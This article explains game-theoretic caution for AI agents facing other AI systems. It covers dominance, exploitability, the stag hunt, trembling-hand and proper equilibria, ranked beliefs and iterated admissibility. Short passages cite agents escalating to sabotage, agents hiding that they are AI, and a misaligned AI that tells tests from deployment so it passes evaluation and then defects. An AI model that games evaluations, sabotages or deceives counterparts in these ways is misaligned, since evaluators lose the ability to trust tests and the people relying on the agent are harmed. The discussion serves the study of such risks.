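# Robust caution toward other AI systems in strategic interaction

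## The basic ideas of games, beliefs and caution

Robust caution between AI systems means choosing actions that still turn out tolerably when another system behaves unexpectedly. A trading program or a negotiating assistant has to form a belief about what the other system will do, and that belief can be wrong. Research on how to act under this uncertainty draws on decision theory and machine learning, but most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the formal study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, trace the subject back to Antoine Cournot's 1838 analysis of a two-firm market. It became a separate field with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book.

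### Games, strategies and beliefs

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player likes the outcome. When the outcome is uncertain, the player compares expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. Payoffs already include the player's attitude to risk. Turocy and von Stengel give the example of a customer tempted to break a software licence. If the customer dreads the embarrassment of getting caught, the payoff for getting caught is lower than the fine alone would make it. So an agent that maximises expected payoff is not necessarily reckless, and any reason for further caution has to come from doubt about the probabilities themselves.

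Here one player is always the agent and the other is its counterpart, whether rival or partner. In a game with a single move, a strategy is just an action. In a longer game, it is a complete plan covering every point at which the player might have to move. A mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 from the counterpart if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A player whose choice the other can foresee will lose, so each does well to randomise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes a second reading of mixed strategies, in which nobody randomises and the probabilities express other people's uncertainty about what a player will do. Both readings fit software, since some programs draw random numbers and others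 are deterministic but opaque to whoever is facing them.

A belief, in this literature, is a probability distribution over the counterpart's strategies. A best reply to a belief is a strategy whose expected payoff under that belief is at least as high as that of any alternative. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that other agents' acts are like natural disasters in that they are facts about an uncertain world to which a player attaches degrees of belief. This comparison is a simple starting point, but it is imperfect because a counterpart, unlike a storm, may change its behavior in response to a prediction.

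One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the counterpart does, so the dominated strategy is never the best choice under any belief. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating because it gives 3 rather than 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. By a standard theorem, a strategy is strictly dominated, possibly by a mixed strategy, exactly when no belief makes it a best reply. The theorem assumes that the counterpart's choice does not depend on the agent's own. An agent that faces a copy of itself may doubt this assumption. If it expects the copy to match whatever it does, it expects to get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

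One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. For example, option A might give a payoff of 1 whatever happens, while option B gives 1 if the counterpart goes left and 0 if it goes right. An agent certain that the counterpart will go left has no reason to prefer either option. If the agent gives right any positive probability, even one in a billion, A is the only best reply. More generally, a weakly dominated strategy is never a best reply to a full-support belief, which is a belief that gives every possible strategy of the counterpart some positive probability. Every other strategy is a best reply to at least one full-support belief.

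A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has at least one, provided players may use mixed strategies. In terms of beliefs, two players reach an equilibrium when each replies optimally to a prediction of what the other will do and both predictions are right. Requiring both predictions to be right is a strong condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a coordination game in which two players want to pick matching options, and each is certain but mistaken about the other's choice. Each replies optimally to a wrong prediction, so they fail to match.

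### What a strategy can guarantee

An agent that distrusts its predictions can choose the strategy whose worst-case expected payoff is highest, called the security or maximin strategy. Turocy and von Stengel illustrate it with the software vendor in the licence example. If the vendor inspects, it loses 1 when the customer has complied and 6 when the customer has cheated. If it doesn't inspect, it loses nothing in the first case and 10 in the second. Inspecting is the security strategy because it limits the loss to 6. However, the inspection is wasted whenever the customer complies, and a customer who follows its own security strategy always complies.

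Security and equilibrium come together in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. There, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff even if the other player departs from the equilibrium. That guaranteed payoff is the value of the game. It gives a baseline for measuring how vulnerable a strategy is. The exploitability of a strategy is the most a counterpart can win by replying to it as well as possible, minus what the counterpart would get from the value of the game:

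exploitability of *s* = (counterpart's best-reply payoff against *s*) − (game's value to the counterpart)

Matching pennies has value 0. An agent that shows heads half the time has exploitability 0. If it shows heads 60 per cent of the time, a counterpart that always shows tails wins 60 per cent of the rounds and loses 40 per cent, so the exploitability is 0.2 a round.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) states that in poker-like games, an equilibrium strategy, which has zero exploitability, can forgo as much as the whole extra gain that a best reply would win against a fixed opponent that plays badly. If the counterpart in matching pennies always shows heads, the half-and-half agent earns nothing, while an agent that also always shows heads earns 1 every round. But always showing heads has an exploitability of 1, the largest the game allows. *StratFormer* (2026), which describes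 a system for modelling poker opponents, notes more generally that a best reply to a fixed opponent can become highly exploitable if the model of the opponent is wrong.

### The stag hunt

Most dealings between AI systems are not zero-sum, so an agent's worst case may be one in which its counterpart also harms itself. The stag hunt is the simplest useful example. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, takes it from a story in Rousseau. Two hunters each choose whether to hunt stag or hare. They can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In each cell below, the agent's payoff comes first.

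| | Counterpart hunts stag | Counterpart hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Let *p* be the probability the agent gives to the counterpart hunting stag. Hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*, and hunting hare gives 3 whatever the counterpart does. An agent that maximises expected payoff therefore hunts stag only if 4*p* ≥ 3, which means *p* ≥ 3/4. At exactly 3/4 it is indifferent. An agent that thinks the counterpart is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects 2 from hunting stag, so it hunts hare.

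The security strategy is to hunt hare, which guarantees 3, while hunting stag guarantees 0. Mixing does not help, because an agent that hunts stag with probability *q* guarantees itself an expected payoff of only 3(1 − *q*). Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both Nash equilibria, but two hunters who play safe get 3 each instead of the 4 they could have had. Reaching the better equilibrium requires what Skyrms calls "a measure of trust".

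How much trust a player needs depends on the payoffs. Turocy and von Stengel analyse a large population of network users who each choose high- or low-bandwidth equipment. Any two who meet play a game with the same structure. Each gets a payoff of 5 if both have high bandwidth, a user with low bandwidth always gets 1, and a user with high bandwidth gets 0 if the other has low. A new user therefore does better with high bandwidth once more than 1/5 of the others have it. If the risky choice gives 0 when the other player doesn't also make it, this threshold is the safe payoff divided by the payoff when both take the risk.

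### How a good prediction goes wrong

If the agent's payoff for hunting stag alone is −100 and the other payoffs in the stag hunt stay the same, the condition for hunting stag becomes 4*p* − 100(1 − *p*) ≥ 3. This requires *p* to be at least 103/104, or about 0.990. An agent that estimates *p* at 0.995 expects 3.48 from hunting stag, so it hunts stag. If *p* is actually 0.98, hunting stag yields 1.92 on average, and the agent should have taken the hare for 3. The agent will not quickly learn of its mistake from experience, because a counterpart that hunts stag 98% of the time has a 36% chance of doing so in fifty hunts in a row.

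A prediction leaves out some of the counterpart's strategies or gives them little weight, and even an unlikely strategy can cause a large loss. Leaving a strategy out is worse than underrating it, because a strategy given zero probability doesn't affect the expected payoff, however large the loss it would cause. The omission is more fundamental when the agent has never conceived of the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this unawareness from the belief that an action is impossible, and notes that the usual models of belief in games cannot represent unawareness. Theorists have responded to these problems in several ways, including replacing the single belief with a set of beliefs, and judging actions by their worst case or by regret, the shortfall from what the best alternative would have earned.

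The best approach for an agent depends partly on why its counterparts surprise it. A counterpart may simply make a mistake, such as misreading a price or losing track of the task. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes failures caused by incompetence and vulnerability from those caused by agents competently pursuing their goals. A counterpart may also have different goals from those the agent assumed, so a move that looks senseless may be a best reply under the counterpart's real payoffs. These goals need not be unusual. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites an Anthropic study in which Claude agents with incompatible goals escalated to sabotage.

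Sometimes a prediction is wrong because the agent's own model is wrong, even though the counterpart is behaving as it always has. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a likely example. Companies build and test customer-facing agents assuming they will deal with humans, but those agents may increasingly meet other people's AI agents, which might not disclose that they are AI. Deliberate deception differs from all of these causes because the counterpart has chosen its past behaviour to produce a wrong prediction. A correct prediction can also become wrong a week later because the counterpart has learned.

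A single odd move rarely reveals its cause. If a partner hunts hare after hunting stag twenty times, any of these explanations could be true, and they call for different responses. A slip is little evidence about the next hunt, whereas deception would make all twenty stag hunts less reliable as evidence of cooperation. Stalnaker framed the choice as whether to treat a surprising action as an isolated mistake or as a sign of how the player will behave in future, and no theorem settles which is right in a given case.

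### Fixed, adaptive and trained counterparts

Suppose the agent shows heads 60 per cent of the time in matching pennies. A fixed counterpart does not change its strategy in response to the agent's play, so its record is a fair guide to its future play, and the agent can estimate the strategy and reply to it. An adaptive counterpart notices the surplus of heads and gradually plays tails more often. Its record then reflects a strategy it has partly abandoned, and the agent's own play helped to cause the change.

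A counterpart may be trained against the agent before they meet. It may have played a million rounds against a copy of the agent, so it shows tails from the first round. Its strategy may never change during play, but its designers chose that strategy for the damage it does to this particular agent. Good results against ordinary counterparts are then weak evidence of safety, and exploitability becomes the relevant measure. The attack relies on the agent not adapting, since an agent that noticed the run of tails and switched to tails itself would win every round from then on.

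All of this applies to human players too, but people are hard to copy. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses what changes when one player can run the other in advance. In its example, Alice has $100,000 and may entrust it to an AI from a company called Bobble. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble split a profit of $50,000; if it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. When Alice cannot check what the AI will do, Bobble defects with high probability in every equilibrium, so she keeps her money. If she can pay $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and learn what it will do, there is a new equilibrium in which she runs the test five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly, while Bobble defects only 7 per cent of the time. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000.

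The same ability is dangerous when a rival has it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, simulation benefits only the player who simulates. The other player can partly protect itself by randomising. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) studies the case where a simulation reveals the probabilities in a mixed strategy but not the move that will be played.

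Alice's test works only if the AI cannot tell the sandbox from the real thing, or cannot act on the difference. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out that a good enough simulation can leave an AI unsure which situation it is in. We can calculate how much this uncertainty helps the evaluator in a game from *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), in which an evaluator tests one copy of a possibly misaligned AI and then decides whether to deploy a second. Suppose the evaluator deploys the second copy only if the first does not defect. An AI that cannot tell test from deployment must defect with the same probability *q* in both, so the probability that it passes the test and then defects is *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 1/4. An AI that can tell them apart can pass the test and defect after deployment every time. Repeated probing therefore gives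 strong evidence about a counterpart if it cannot recognise a probe, but poor evidence otherwise.

Testing how a current language model will behave takes little effort. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play buyer and seller in a contract game, then put some of the same decisions to fresh copies with no memory of earlier turns. Most outcomes were identical in every game played under the same conditions. Anyone who can run a few trials of such a counterpart beforehand will often know what it will do, at least until its developer retrains it. Agents built on the same model also tend to make correlated choices, according to the Anthropic study that *Guardrails Between Agents* cites, so a poor decision does more harm because it tends to recur across many of them. A weakness that a rival finds in one copy is probably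 present in the rest.

Forms of caution differ in how much expected payoff the agent gives up. With tie-breaking caution, the agent considers unlikely strategies only to choose between options that are otherwise equally good, such as A and B above, so it loses no expected payoff under its best estimate. With costly caution, the agent accepts a lower expected payoff under that estimate in return for protection. For example, it may believe the counterpart will hunt stag with probability 0.9 but still hunt hare, choosing a certain payoff of 3 over an expected payoff of 3.6.

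## Allowing for strategies a rational counterpart would not play

A cautious agent gives some weight to every strategy its counterpart could play. An agent that believes its counterpart is rational expects it to avoid bad strategies. These two principles can contradict each other, even in a game where each player has only two strategies. Samuelson (1991) set out the problem in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, and Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin (2019) give the standard example in *Strategic Cautiousness as an Expression of Robustness to Ambiguity*. Ann is the agent, Bob is her counterpart, and Ann's payoff is listed first.

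| | Bob plays L | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays T** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Ann plays D** | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |

If Ann plays T, Bob gets 1 whether he plays L or R. If she plays D, he gets 2 from L and 0 from R. L therefore weakly dominates R, and Bob plays L if he thinks there is any chance that Ann will play D. Ann has no dominated strategy, since T is better against L and D is better against R.

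If Ann is cautious, her belief must give R some positive probability. But if she thinks Bob is rational and cautious, she can work out that he will not play R, so her belief should give it probability zero. No single probability distribution can do both, so her two reasons for the belief are inconsistent. Game theorists call this the inclusion-exclusion problem. It doesn't affect her choice here, because she prefers T whenever R has a probability below one half.

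Samuelson proved that two assumptions about players can contradict each other. The first is that it is common knowledge that both players avoid weakly dominated strategies, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. The second is that each player keeps open every strategy that is not weakly dominated given what the other might do. If Ann might play D, Bob keeps only L. If Bob keeps only L, Ann keeps only T. But once Bob knows that Ann will play T, he does equally well with either strategy, so he keeps R as well, and D becomes reasonable for Ann again. Samuelson considered letting players discard some undominated strategies too, which can remove the contradiction, but then something other than dominance has to explain why they discard them. He did not find the contradiction surprising, since people avoid weakly dominated strategies because they can't be sure what the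 other player will do, and common knowledge makes them surer than a probability of one would.

### Trembling hands

In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed treating every strategy as one a player might choose by accident, as if their hand had trembled. His method requires each player to play every strategy with at least some small probability, finds the equilibria of this changed game, and then lets these minimum probabilities shrink to zero. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of some such sequence of equilibria.

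In Samuelson's game, suppose each player slips with probability ε and plays the action they did not intend. If Ann intends T, Bob expects (1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 2 = 1 + ε from L and only 1 − ε from R. He therefore intends L and plays R with probability ε. Ann then expects 1 − ε from T and ε from D, so she intends T for any ε below one half. As ε shrinks to zero, the probability that they play T and L approaches one.

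Trembles rule out every equilibrium except the one in which Bob plays L for certain and Ann gets 1. Without trembles, Bob gets the same payoff from L and R when Ann plays T, so there is a Nash equilibrium for every mixture in which he plays R at most half the time. In the worst of these equilibria, Ann gets only 1/2.

Selten's definition doesn't restrict which mistakes are more likely than others. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, also requires worse mistakes to be much less likely. If one strategy gives a player a lower payoff than another, its probability can be at most ε times the other's, and ε again shrinks to zero. In Samuelson's game each player has only one possible mistake, so there are no mistakes to rank and Ann still plays T.

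A variant of matching pennies shows the difference. The agent hides a penny heads up or tails up. The counterpart can either guess which side is up, and win the penny if it is right, or grab the penny. Grabbing always works, so the agent expects to lose the penny however it hides it, and every way of hiding it is trembling-hand perfect. Suppose the agent usually hides it heads up. Guessing tails is then a worse mistake than guessing heads, so under Myerson's rule it is much rarer. If the counterpart does guess, it will almost certainly guess heads, so the agent would do better to hide the penny tails up. The same argument rules out favouring tails, so in the only proper equilibrium, the agent hides the penny each way half the time. This prepares the agent for a guess it doesn't expect and leaves it no worse off if the counterpart grabs the penny.

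### Ranked beliefs

In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) model a cautious player's beliefs rather than the trembles that might disrupt play. They replace the single probability distribution with a finite ranked list of distributions, called a lexicographic probability system. The player compares strategies by their expected payoff under the first distribution, breaks ties using the second, and so on down the list, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second. The player treats events that have positive probability only under lower-ranked distributions as infinitely less likely than those with positive probability under the first, but still possible.

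Their example is a bet on a die that will almost certainly land on a face but could conceivably land on an edge. The first distribution gives each face a probability of 1/6, and the second gives each of the twelve edges 1/12. One bet pays *v* dollars if the die lands on face 1. Another pays $1 if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. When *v* is exactly 1, the bets tie under the first distribution, and the player chooses the second bet because it also pays on an edge. When *v* is 1.01, the player takes the first bet, and would do so even if the second paid a million dollars on an edge.

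Ann's list can put L first, with probability 1, and R second, with probability 1. T then earns her 1 under the first belief and 0 under the second, while D earns 0 and then 1. She chooses T on the first belief alone, so R has no influence on her choice even though she has not ruled it out. Bob's list puts T first and D second. He gets 1 from either strategy under the first belief, so he consults the second, where L gives him 2 and R gives him 0. He therefore chooses L because he is cautious enough not to rule out D, and Ann gets 1 rather than the 0 she would get if he chose R.

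If every strategy of the counterpart has positive weight in at least one belief on a player's list, the player never picks a weakly dominated strategy. The dominating strategy does at least as well under every belief on the list, and strictly better under the first belief that gives weight to a case where it has a higher payoff. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) characterises both Selten's and Myerson's equilibria using such lists.

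The agent still needs a way to order the unlikely strategies. Liu (2018), in *Characterizing Permissibility, Proper Rationalizability, and Iterated Admissibility by Incomplete Information*, compares ways of doing this using an example in which the counterpart gets 3, 2 and 1 from strategies C, D and E, whatever the agent does. Myerson's principle ranks them C, D, E. If E instead gives the counterpart 4 when the agent plays one particular strategy, C and E can each be the counterpart's best choice under some belief, but D never can. A second principle, based only on whether a strategy could be rational, then ranks both C and E ahead of D.

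Liu also shows that these unlikely moves need not be mistakes. The agent can treat D as the best choice of a counterpart with different payoffs, and rank the possible payoffs by how close they are to the expected ones. The same choices follow either way. The model can therefore represent a counterpart with unexpected goals as easily as one that makes mistakes, though it gives both the same infinitesimal weight.

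### Removing dominated strategies in rounds

Asking whether a strategy could be rational leads to iterated admissibility. The first round of this procedure removes every weakly dominated strategy of every player. The second removes every strategy that is weakly dominated in the remaining game, and the rounds continue until no more strategies can be removed. In Samuelson's game, the first round removes R. Against L, T earns Ann 1 and D earns her 0, so the second round removes D, leaving T and L.

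Samuelson pointed out that the result can depend on the order of removal, which is why the definition removes every strategy it can in each round. Samuelson also noted that the procedure discards strategies for reasons that later disappear. Bob gives up R only because Ann might play D, but then D is removed too. R would now do as well as L, but it stays removed.

The procedure can also make strong predictions. *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (Catonini and De Vito, 2023; journal version 2024) uses a game in which Ann can take a safe option, *u*, or try to coordinate with Bob.

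| | Bob plays ℓ | Bob plays r |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays u** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Ann plays m** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann plays d** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Ann has no reason to play *d*, because *u* always gives her more. Once *d* is eliminated, ℓ weakly dominates r for Bob, since it gives him more against *m* and the same against *u*. Once r is eliminated, Ann prefers *m* to *u*, so she should pass up the safe 2 and get 3. In effect, Bob reasons that if Ann has not taken the safe option, she must be aiming for the only outcome that gives her more.

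### Can players reason all the way?

Iterated admissibility is easy to compute, but it is harder to say what players would have to believe about each other to follow it. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008) answered this in *Admissibility in Games* using ranked beliefs. In their account, a player is rational only if she rules nothing out and chooses best under the resulting list. Ann "assumes" something if she considers it infinitely more likely than its opposite. If she ranks L ahead of R, she assumes that Bob is rational without ruling out that he isn't, which resolves Samuelson's problem.

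Ann must also have beliefs about Bob's beliefs. The theory gives each player a collection of possible types, where a type fixes what the player believes about the other's strategy and type, and the outcome can depend on which types are included. Suppose, in the game with the safe option, that Ann and Bob each have only one possible type. Bob's list could put *u* first, *d* second and *m* third, which leads him to play r. Ann expects r, so she takes the safe option. Both are rational, and each assumes that the other is, yet they don't reach the predicted outcome. If we add a type of Ann who expects ℓ, then *m* is rational for that type, but *d* is not rational for any type. If Bob assumes that Ann is rational, he must now rank *m* ahead of *d*, so he plays ℓ.

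Brandenburger and colleagues call a collection of types complete if it includes every list that rules nothing out and at least one that rules something out. The second requirement reflects the idea that if Ann considers everything possible, she should consider it possible that Bob does not. Brandenburger and colleagues proved that, in a complete collection, the strategies of two rational players survive one round of removal. If each player also assumes that the other is rational, their strategies survive two rounds. In general, *m* orders of assumption give exactly the strategies that survive *m* + 1 rounds.

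A finite game runs out of removals after finitely many rounds, so a finite number of orders is always enough for any one game. But the number varies from game to game, and the three authors wanted a single condition that would work for all of them. The natural candidate is common assumption of rationality, in which the orders go on without end. They proved that it is impossible under three conditions:

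- the collection of types is complete;
- it is continuous, which means roughly that similar types have similar beliefs;
- at least one player's own choice can make a difference to that player's payoff.

The reason is that Ann's list is finite. Some of Bob's types satisfy the first order of reasoning but not the second, some satisfy the second but not the third, and so on. Ann has to rank each of these groups below the one that reasons a step further, so each needs its own place on her list. Eventually she reaches the top and has no higher place for the types that reason further.

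Two later results suggest that the obstacle lies more in the definition of caution than in iterated admissibility itself. Keisler and Lee (2023), in *Common Assumption of Rationality*, constructed complete but discontinuous collections of types in which common assumption of rationality is possible and gives exactly the iteratively admissible strategies. They also showed that for each such collection there is a continuous one that generates the same beliefs about beliefs but requires more caution before a player counts as assuming something.

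Under the 2008 definition, Ann has to consider every combination of strategy and type that a rational Bob might have before she considers that he might be irrational. Catonini and De Vito require her to cover only the strategies, because her payoff depends on what Bob does, not on what he is thinking. In their definition, Ann "cautiously believes" an event if every distribution down to some point on her list gives the event probability 1, and those distributions together give positive probability to every strategy Bob might play if the event is true.

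With this change, Ann no longer runs out of places. The set of types that pass each further test may keep shrinking forever, but the set of strategies stops shrinking after finitely many rounds, and from then on a list that passed one test can pass the next. Catonini and De Vito proved that players can be cautious and rational, cautiously believe this of each other, and so on without end, and that the strategies they might then play are exactly the iteratively admissible ones. The collection of types must be rich enough to represent all the beliefs about beliefs that arise in any finite collection, which completeness alone does not guarantee. For every finite game in which each player has at least two strategies, they found a complete, continuous collection in which the endless version of their condition fails too.

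Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin also reach iterated admissibility, but with an unranked set of beliefs instead of a ranked list. All these results bear on whether anyone could have good reasons for following the procedure. They don't change the calculation for someone designing an agent, because the rounds of removal are the same.

### What tie-breaking caution buys

All of these remedies are forms of tie-breaking caution, so even a huge loss against an unlikely strategy cannot outweigh a gain against the expected one. Suppose that in Samuelson's game Ann loses 1,000 if she plays T and Bob plays R, with the other payoffs unchanged. Her list still puts L first and R second. T gives her 1 against L and −1,000 against R, while D gives her 0 against L and 1 against R. She still chooses T because it does better against L, and R would matter only if T and D tied there.

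Let *q* be the actual probability that Bob plays R. Ann's expected payoff is (1 − *q*) − 1,000*q* = 1 − 1,001*q* from T, and *q* from D. T is better only if *q* is below 1/1,002, or about 0.1%.

| Probability that Bob plays R | Ann's expected payoff from T | Ann's expected payoff from D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05% | 0.4995 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1% | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1% | −9.01 | 0.01 |

If Bob plays R once in a hundred games, Ann loses about 9 a game on average by playing T, and she would have lost nothing by playing D. The other remedies don't help, and they would still select T if her loss against R were a billion instead of 1,000. Selten's trembles would move her to D if they stayed above 0.1%, but they shrink to zero, and T is selected in the limit. Myerson's rule makes a mistake rarer the more the player who makes it loses, so Ann's loss doesn't affect how likely R is. Iterated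 admissibility removes R in the first round, before Ann's payoff against it can matter.

This follows from the design of the theory, which Blume and colleagues built to avoid trade-offs between possibilities. They observe that if every possibility has an ordinary positive probability, a decision maker has to weigh gains in each one against gains in all the others. Ann can restore the trade-off by moving R into her first belief, but then she no longer considers it infinitely more likely that Bob is rational than that he is not. She also needs an accurate estimate of *q*, as in the stag hunt with a large loss.

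Iterated admissibility can even lead an agent away from safety. Once the first belief is fixed, using a ranked list sacrifices no expected payoff under that belief, but reasoning in rounds also determines what the first belief is. In the game with the safe option, this reasoning leads Ann to give up a certain 2 for a strategy that yields 3 if Bob reasons the same way and 0 if he doesn't. She should do this only if she is at least two-thirds sure that he will play ℓ. If Bob is used to players like Ann choosing *d*, he will play r, and his reasoning may involve no mistake.

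The theorists were trying to improve predictions, so it would be unfair to hold this against them. Many games have several Nash equilibria, and a refinement is meant to discard those that depend on a player being indifferent to a foolish choice. *Lexicographic Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* describes the aim as finding preferences under which perfect and proper equilibrium result from rational, self-interested behaviour. Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi (2016), in *Lexicographic Beliefs and Assumption*, call ranked beliefs a fairly standard tool for studying refinements and explaining solution concepts. Brandenburger and colleagues value weak dominance, which matters in games such as auctions and voting, partly because it gives sharp predictions in many applications.

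Infinitesimal weights are an advantage for that purpose. If trembles stayed at 1% in the game with the 1,000 loss, Ann would play D and Bob would play L. That is not an equilibrium of the original game, because Ann would switch to T if she were sure of L, so a theory that predicted it would not be refining the original equilibria. Ann can protect herself against R only by playing D, and this caution means giving up the whole payoff of 1 that she expects under her best estimate.

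## Choosing what is best under every belief in a set

In Samuelson's game, Ann needs a belief that both includes R and excludes it. Ranked beliefs do this by putting R second. Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin instead let Ann hold several unranked beliefs at once, and count her choice as rational only if it is the best one under all of them. Her uncertainty about Bob is then ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that a player cannot reduce to one probability distribution.

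### Preference by unanimity

The underlying theory of choice comes from *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, by the economist Truman Bewley (2002), which first circulated in 1986. Under the standard theory, two people with the same aims and information who make different decisions must often hold different probabilities, so they should be willing to bet against each other. In practice, people often disagree but seldom bet. Bewley explains this by proposing that each person holds a set of probability distributions and prefers one option to another only if its expected payoff is higher under every distribution in the set. Someone who puts the chance of rain between 30 and 60 per cent will not bet with someone who puts it between 40 and 70 per cent, because the ranges overlap.

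Such preferences are incomplete. If some beliefs in the set favour one option and the rest favour another, the person neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. If they were indifferent, adding one cent to either option would make them prefer it. Here, the beliefs may still disagree after the cent is added.

Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin use a later version of the theory, developed by Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (2010). In Bewley's version, every belief in the set gives every possibility a positive probability. The later version also allows beliefs that give some possibilities zero probability, and Ann needs such a belief to exclude R.

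Each player in the model has a closed convex set of beliefs, so the set contains its own boundary and every weighted average of its members. Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin then define three terms:

- A strategy is rational for a player if it is a best reply to every belief in her set.
- A player is cautious if at least one belief in her set has full support.
- A player assumes an event if at least one belief in her set has exactly that event as its support. The belief gives the event probability 1 and leaves out no part of it.

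In the full model, each belief covers Bob's type as well as his strategy, so Ann can also assume things about his reasoning. Caution is then equivalent to assuming that Bob might play any strategy and have any type.

A single belief cannot give positive probability to all of Bob's strategies and also give zero probability to the ones that aren't sensible. A set of beliefs can include one that does each. Expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities, so a strategy that is best under two beliefs is also best under every average of them. To check that a strategy is best under every belief in the set, we therefore only need to check the extreme beliefs.

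### Ann's game with two beliefs

In Samuelson's game, T gives Ann a payoff of 1 if Bob plays L and 0 if he plays R, while D gives her 0 against L and 1 against R. Suppose her set of beliefs ranges from a narrow belief, under which Bob is certain to play L, to a wide belief, which makes her cautious by giving R some positive probability *r*.

Under the narrow belief, T is the only best reply. Under the wide belief, T yields 1 − *r* and D yields *r*. T is therefore best under both exactly when *r* is at most 1/2, that is, when the wide belief gives L a probability of at least 1/2. If *r* is 0.6, D is better under the wide belief, by 0.6 to 0.4, but T is better under the narrow belief, by 1 to 0, so Ann has no rational choice. Randomising does not help, because any chance of playing D lowers her payoff under the narrow belief.

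Bob never has this problem. If his narrow belief gives T probability 1, L and R each yield 1, so both are best. If his wide belief gives D a probability *d*, L yields 1 + *d* and R yields 1 − *d*. L is therefore the only strategy that is best under both beliefs, however small *d* is.

### The three-by-four example

Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin illustrate the model with a larger game. Ann's payoff comes first.

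| | Bob plays A | Bob plays B | Bob plays C | Bob plays D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays H** | 1, 0 | 1, 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 0 |
| **Ann plays M** | 1, 4 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 1, 0 |
| **Ann plays L** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 2 |

Ann's wide belief gives each of Bob's four strategies probability 1/4, and her narrow belief gives A, B and C probability 1/3 each. Bob's wide belief gives each of Ann's strategies 1/3, and his narrow belief gives H and M 1/2 each.

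| Strategy | Expected payoff under the wide belief | Expected payoff under the narrow belief |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: H or M | 1 | 1 |
| Ann: L | 1 | 1/3 |
| Bob: A, B or C | 2 | 2 |
| Bob: D | 2/3 | 0 |

H and M are rational for Ann, and A, B and C are rational for Bob. Ann's narrow belief covers exactly the strategies that are rational for Bob, and Bob's covers exactly those that are rational for Ann. As Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin explain in their working paper, each player is therefore cautious and assumes that the other is rational and cautious.

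Iterated admissibility, which removes weakly dominated strategies in rounds, gives the same answer. Bob does at least as well with C as with D against every strategy Ann has, and better against H and M, so the first round removes D. Without D, L never gives Ann a higher payoff than H and sometimes gives her a lower one, so the second round removes L.

The example also shows why "assumes" has to mean more than "gives probability 1". If Ann's narrow belief gave probability 1 to C, it would still give probability 1 to Bob being rational. But H, M and L would all yield 1 under that belief, and L would be best under both of her beliefs. She rejects L only because her narrow belief has to cover A and B as well.

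### A belief for every round

Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin's main theorem applies to a complete collection of types, where every possible set of beliefs belongs to some type. They prove that if a player is rational and cautious, and there is common assumption of both, then her strategy is iteratively admissible. Common assumption means that she assumes the other player is rational and cautious, assumes that he assumes the same of her, and so on without end. Conversely, every iteratively admissible strategy is rational for some type that meets all these conditions.

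The conditions lead to iterated admissibility one round at a time. Since Ann is cautious, one of her beliefs has all of Bob's strategies in its support. No weakly dominated strategy is a best reply to that belief, so her choice survives the first round. Since she assumes that Bob is rational and cautious, another of her beliefs has as its support exactly the strategies that survive his first round. A best reply to that belief cannot be weakly dominated once Bob's discarded strategies are removed, so her choice also survives the second round. Each further step of reasoning adds a belief with a smaller support and takes her choice through another round. If Bob loses a strategy between two rounds, Ann needs a different belief for each round because the required supports differ.

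Conversely, if a strategy survives every round, then for each round there is a belief that covers the remaining strategies and makes this strategy a best reply. The strategy is rational for a player who holds the set of all these beliefs.

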